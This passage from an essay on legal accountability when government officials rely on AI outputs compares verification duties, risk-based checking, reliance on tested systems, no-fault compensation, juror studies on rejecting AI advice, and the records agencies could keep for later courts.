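This standard suits the Reno case, because reading a licence takes seconds. But the officer did read the licence, and decided that it was evidence of fraud. A duty to check must therefore also require officers to resolve any conflict between the AI's advice and what they find before making an arrest.

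Checking individual debts against tax records is a poor way to verify a debt formula. As in Australia's Robodebt scheme, every debt could match the tax record and the formula could still be unlawful. Officials could find that problem only by getting a legal opinion on the formula itself.

Checking the briefing's 400 claims at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, adds that a text doesn't show what it leaves out, so finding an omission means redoing the work. At that point the agency might as well write the briefing without AI, as Ascher's rule would suggest.

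An agency with thousands of cases may instead keep the software and tell staff to sign for every output. When something goes wrong, the person who signed is the easiest to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and found that people may assign responsibility to an operator who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver. According to the ethnography organisation EPIC, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

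Asha, the hypothetical official who signs 200 debt letters a day, could easily end up in this position. But the nearest person is sometimes at fault. It is fair to blame an official for missing an error if she had the time to check, access to the evidence and the authority to change the result. Asha lacks the time, whereas the officer in Reno had the licence in his hand, although his sergeant shared responsibility for the arrest.

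### Checking in proportion to the risk

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers that how much they should verify depends on the AI tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Similarly, an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended a risk-based framework for government that includes human oversight and continuing monitoring, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). For the highest-stakes decisions, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests requiring officials to give their own reasons instead of just accepting or rejecting the software's answer.

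The arrest in Reno needs the most checking, because the harm is serious and the check is easy. For the briefing, the official can focus on checking the claims that support the recommendation. If there are ten, this takes 50 minutes. Checking a random sample of 40 claims would take four times as long and still have about an 81% chance of missing both errors. If the errors are among the other 390 claims, they probably matter less.

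The agency can also make each check easier. *Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI* describes officials who have plenty of information but cannot verify whether it is true or what it is based on. Its suggestions include having the model answer from retrieved documents and adopting institutional procedures for verifying AI-generated content. Officials are more likely to read the source of a claim if they can open it with one click.

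If the agency measures risk case by case, it can adopt a debt formula without verifying it enough. A $2,000 debt may not seem to justify a legal opinion, but a formula that produces hundreds of thousands of such debts does. The agency therefore has to assess the stakes of the method as well as those of each case.

Williams mainly objects that nobody has the evidence this standard needs. To adjust their checking sensibly, lawyers would have to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not the other two factors. Institutions rely on procedures instead. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a law firm's written policy required independent verification, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material.

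Experience with a tool is a poor substitute for this evidence. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that a supplier can change the model or its settings at any time, so a tool that worked well last week may not work well today. It says lawyers should treat any output that could affect a client's rights as unverified until they have confirmed it.

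These objections are a good reason not to relax checks on a hunch, but they don't defeat the standard. Even if an official doesn't know the error rate, she can often judge how much harm an error would do, whether the agency could reverse it and how long a check would take. Where the rate is unknown, the agency should have to assume that errors are common enough to justify a quick check, which would give it a reason to measure the rate.

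### Relying on a tested system

The law professor Cary Coglianese writes in *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* (The Regulatory Review) that American administrative law almost certainly lets agencies rely on a well-trained and validated AI tool, even for fundamental tasks. The agency must show that the tool works as intended and "achieves the justified objectives". Green also wants institutions, not individual reviewers, to be the main safeguard.

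*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses encouraging the testing of AI agents in general by offering immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. Many public officials already have immunity, so a similar bargain for them would mean losing some of it if the agency had not tested its system.

Coglianese gives an example of what happens without testing. DOGE staff asked a language model which contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs were not "directly supporting patient care". The model apparently picked out contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its results.

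Testing will expose an unlawful debt formula only if it covers the legal basis as well as the arithmetic.

In Reno, even excellent test results for the software would not have justified ignoring the licence, because an error rate is an average over many people, most of whom carry no papers that contradict the match. Courts already treat reliance on superiors and lawyers as less reasonable when there are warning signs, and they should treat reliance on software the same way.

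Coglianese received a recommendation from ChatGPT that the Environmental Protection Agency lower its ozone standard from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He notes that the agency sets only one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can test how often the model's choice of standard is correct. Officials would still have to compare the alternatives themselves. But an agency could measure how often a model's briefings get facts wrong, and then let officials accept routine facts from a briefing without accepting its recommendation.

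If officials are allowed to rely on the agency's tests, and the agency blames its supplier, perhaps nobody will answer for an error. Professor Christian Sandvig, quoted by the University of Michigan, saw this "accountability gap" in Michigan's unemployment system. Naming a responsible manager helps. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that in Australia the head of a federal body must set up systems of risk oversight, and every official owes a duty of care and diligence. A manager who never tested the software might have breached that duty.

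In *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System*, Qian (2026) would also let people harmed by welfare software sue in negligence over its design. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), young offenders escaped from their supervisors and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords treated the decision to give them more freedom as policy, but the officers' supervision of them as an operational matter that required care. Qian argues that designing an algorithm is part of operating it, and relies on Dutton v Bognor Regis (1972). Dutton is weak authority in England because the House of Lords overruled it in 1990. The argument is still attractive for a scheme like Robodebt, where the fault lay in the design and no caseworker could have corrected it.

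### Keeping people who can check

Testing also requires auditors who can do the work without the software. Public defenders who teach told researchers that trainees who rely too much on AI may not learn to gather information efficiently or make decisions under pressure. A British public servant quoted in *Fault Lines* (2026) worried about AI "eating into critical thinking skills".

Another described a near miss in which a social worker had Copilot summarise an assessment, read the summary and found that it described something completely different. If she had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan. She presumably noticed because she knew the case, and someone who had only ever read summaries might have missed the error.

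These interviews describe people's concerns and do not measure how quickly skill declines. But a shortage of skill can delay checks, as when HMRC's Child Benefit scheme postponed its payroll check for lack of experienced staff. An agency can preserve some skill by having staff decide a random share of cases from the original evidence before they see the software's answer. It can also use those cases for its audit.

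### Compensation without fault

Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* argues that neither negligence nor strict liability works well for AI, because the systems are opaque, many parties contribute to them and the harm is often spread widely. No-fault compensation would remove the need to identify who was careless. Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* proposes that the state help pay for harm from AI products that companies test under a regulator's supervision. The case for state payment seems stronger when the state runs the system itself and people cannot opt out.

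India has no dedicated statute on compensating people harmed by government algorithms, according to Bar and Bench's *India's AI Mission has ₹10,371.92 crore but zero money for victims*. The article raises the question of what the state owes a family when someone starves because of an error in a government verification system, as it reports happened to Santoshi Kumari. Her family should not have to work out which official or contractor was careless before receiving compensation.

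No-fault compensation also fixes a problem with the Hand formula, which can leave people uncompensated for their losses. In the earlier example, the agency was not negligent when it skipped $800,000 of checks, so 200 people bore losses totaling $400,000. Under a no-fault scheme, the agency would pay them $400,000 and still have no reason to spend twice as much on checks. If 1% of the debts were false, it would owe $2 million, and the checks would cost less than compensation.

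Compensation only works if it comes from the agency's own budget and people receive it. Very few of the eligible families whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended had received any. Payment should therefore be automatic once the agency or a tribunal has found the error.

Under a no-fault scheme, victims of the debt formula would not have to prove what any official knew, and Killinger would not have to overcome the officer's immunity. But police sometimes arrest innocent people on good evidence, so the scheme's designers would have to either cover all of them or explain why only those identified by software deserve payment. The scheme would be even harder to apply to the briefing, because a false claim that leads to a bad policy may leave thousands of people slightly worse off, and nobody can easily say how much each is owed.

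A government might also decide that an unlawful scheme is worth the compensation it would have to pay. The University of Würzburg's *Subproject 3* raises the possibility that officials will escape responsibility if the state answers for the software's errors. Neither outcome is inevitable, because courts can still stop an unlawful scheme and an employer can still discipline an official who knew about an error and hid it.

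The standards therefore distribute costs differently and can go wrong in different ways:

| Standard | Who pays | What it encourages | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every output | The agency, in staff time, and the official who misses an error | Dropping tools that nobody can check | Staff sign without reading |
| Check in proportion to risk | The agency, for the checks, and people harmed by errors in unchecked cases | Using staff time where it prevents the most harm | Managers call cases low-risk to save work |
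| Rely on a tested system | The agency, for testing, and for harm where the law allows claims | Fixing faults that affect many people | Officials ignore evidence in individual cases |
| Compensate without fault | Taxpayers | Measuring and reducing the cost of errors | Agencies treat wrong decisions as a running cost |

A legal system can combine several standards. It could require agencies to test their systems, require officials to resolve any conflicting evidence, and compensate people for the errors that remain.

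### When an official rejects good advice

If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, rejecting its advice may also be careless. Suppose it gets 1% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, officials working alone get 3% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 394 of 10,000 cases, and the software will be right in 297 of those, or about 75%. An official who rejects its answer on instinct will usually be wrong. But if she has seen a document the software never had, the 75% figure is a poor guide to her case.

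Coglianese thinks it would "almost certainly" be arbitrary and capricious for an agency to deliberately not use a tool it knows is better than its staff. This applies to an agency's choice of method and does not mean that an individual official acts unlawfully by rejecting one of the tool's answers.

The best evidence on how people judge such rejections comes from medicine. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged a doctor's treatment of a cancer patient. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

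Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023. They added German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. These are the average ratings:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
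|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose received the lowest ratings in every group. But they had gone against both the AI and normal practice, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of rejecting the AI's advice. A fairer test compares doctors who gave the standard dose with and without the AI's support. In 2020, disagreeing with the AI lowered such a doctor's rating by 1.22 points. The drop was 0.42 in the later American sample and 0.24 among German doctors, where it was not statistically significant. Participants in 2020 also rated doctors who gave the standard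 dose against the AI's advice slightly lower than those who accepted its advice to give an unusual dose. The later study found no meaningful difference between the two in any group.

A study of mock jurors found a clearer penalty for radiologists who missed something AI had caught. Garris (2025) describes the study, which had more than 1,300 participants, in *Fault Lines*, an article in Brown University's medical magazine. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When AI wasn't mentioned, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That fell to 50% when AI had also missed the bleeding and rose to nearly three-quarters when AI had found it. Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

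The radiologist's working method also mattered in a later study of 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. This fell to 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both scenarios. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, warned that doctors who fear blame for disagreeing with AI may order unnecessary tests.

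These results transfer only partly to public officials. Judges, not juries, decide nearly all English negligence claims and those against the US government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Unlike doctors, who owe their patients a duty of care, officials often owe the public none. Participants could also compare the doctor's choice with a standard treatment, but there may be no standard response to a fraud flag against which to compare a caseworker's. Even within medicine, juror studies cover only some of liability's effects. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability also influences the hospitals that adopt AI and the companies that develop it.

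In experiments, American participants read that a judge had released a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. They blamed the judge about as much when an algorithm had advised on the decision as when none had, or slightly more, whether or not the judge had followed the advice. Officials should therefore not count on an algorithm's advice to protect them from blame.

The person harmed also differs. If a caseworker rejects a correct finding that someone owes a debt, the state loses money and nobody sues her. If she rejects a correct warning that a child is in danger, the child may suffer terribly, but English law often treats that as a failure to protect someone and generally imposes no duty to protect. She is therefore more likely to be disciplined than sued for damages.

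An official who rejects an output from a system that has proved more accurate than its human users should have to give a short reason that cites evidence. A reason such as "the licence names someone else" is enough. She should also have to explain why she accepts an output that conflicts with the evidence. If only rejection requires a reason, a busy official will find it easier to accept the output.

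### Records for a later court

A court cannot apply any of these standards fairly without knowing what the official saw and did. In the humanities grants case, the wording of the prompt helped prove discrimination, and Ascher notes that such direct evidence is extremely rare in constitutional litigation. Ascher and Lewis say that agencies using a language model to make rules should explain how they chose and prompted it, how they validated its outputs and why they consider it reliable.

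For decisions about individuals, six records would cover most disputes:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Whether the agency had tested the system that produced the output |
| Prompt and supplied files | Whether the official asked a fair question and included the relevant facts |
| Original output | What the official saw, and whether the error was visible |
| Check made | Which evidence the official opened, when and for how long |
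| Error rate known at the time | Whether relying on the output was reasonable without further checks |
| Warnings received | Whether anyone knew about contrary evidence or legal advice |

The agency has to save the original output because running the prompt again may produce a different answer. Williams notes that a model's performance can change even when its version name stays the same. The standard should use the error rate the agency knew when it acted, since a later audit may reveal problems nobody could have known about at the time.

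A log of checks can also show whether officials are making decisions themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than they could read them, who never override the system, or who override it seemingly at random. Speed is the better sign, because an official who approves a ten-page file in three seconds cannot have read it, while one who never overrides an accurate system may have good reason to follow it.

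New York's courts already keep the AI prompts of judges and staff as institutional records, which are open to audit and disclosure, according to Williams. Disclosure will sometimes be contested, and at least one court in the state has conditionally protected a litigant's prompts as trial preparation material. Prompts about benefits or arrests will also contain personal data, so agencies need to limit who can read them.

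An agency might record fewer of its checks because the records could later be used as evidence against it. A claimant would then be unable to prove that nobody checked the advice. Legislation could remove the advantage of recording less by letting courts presume that an official made no check if the agency was required to record one and cannot produce the record.
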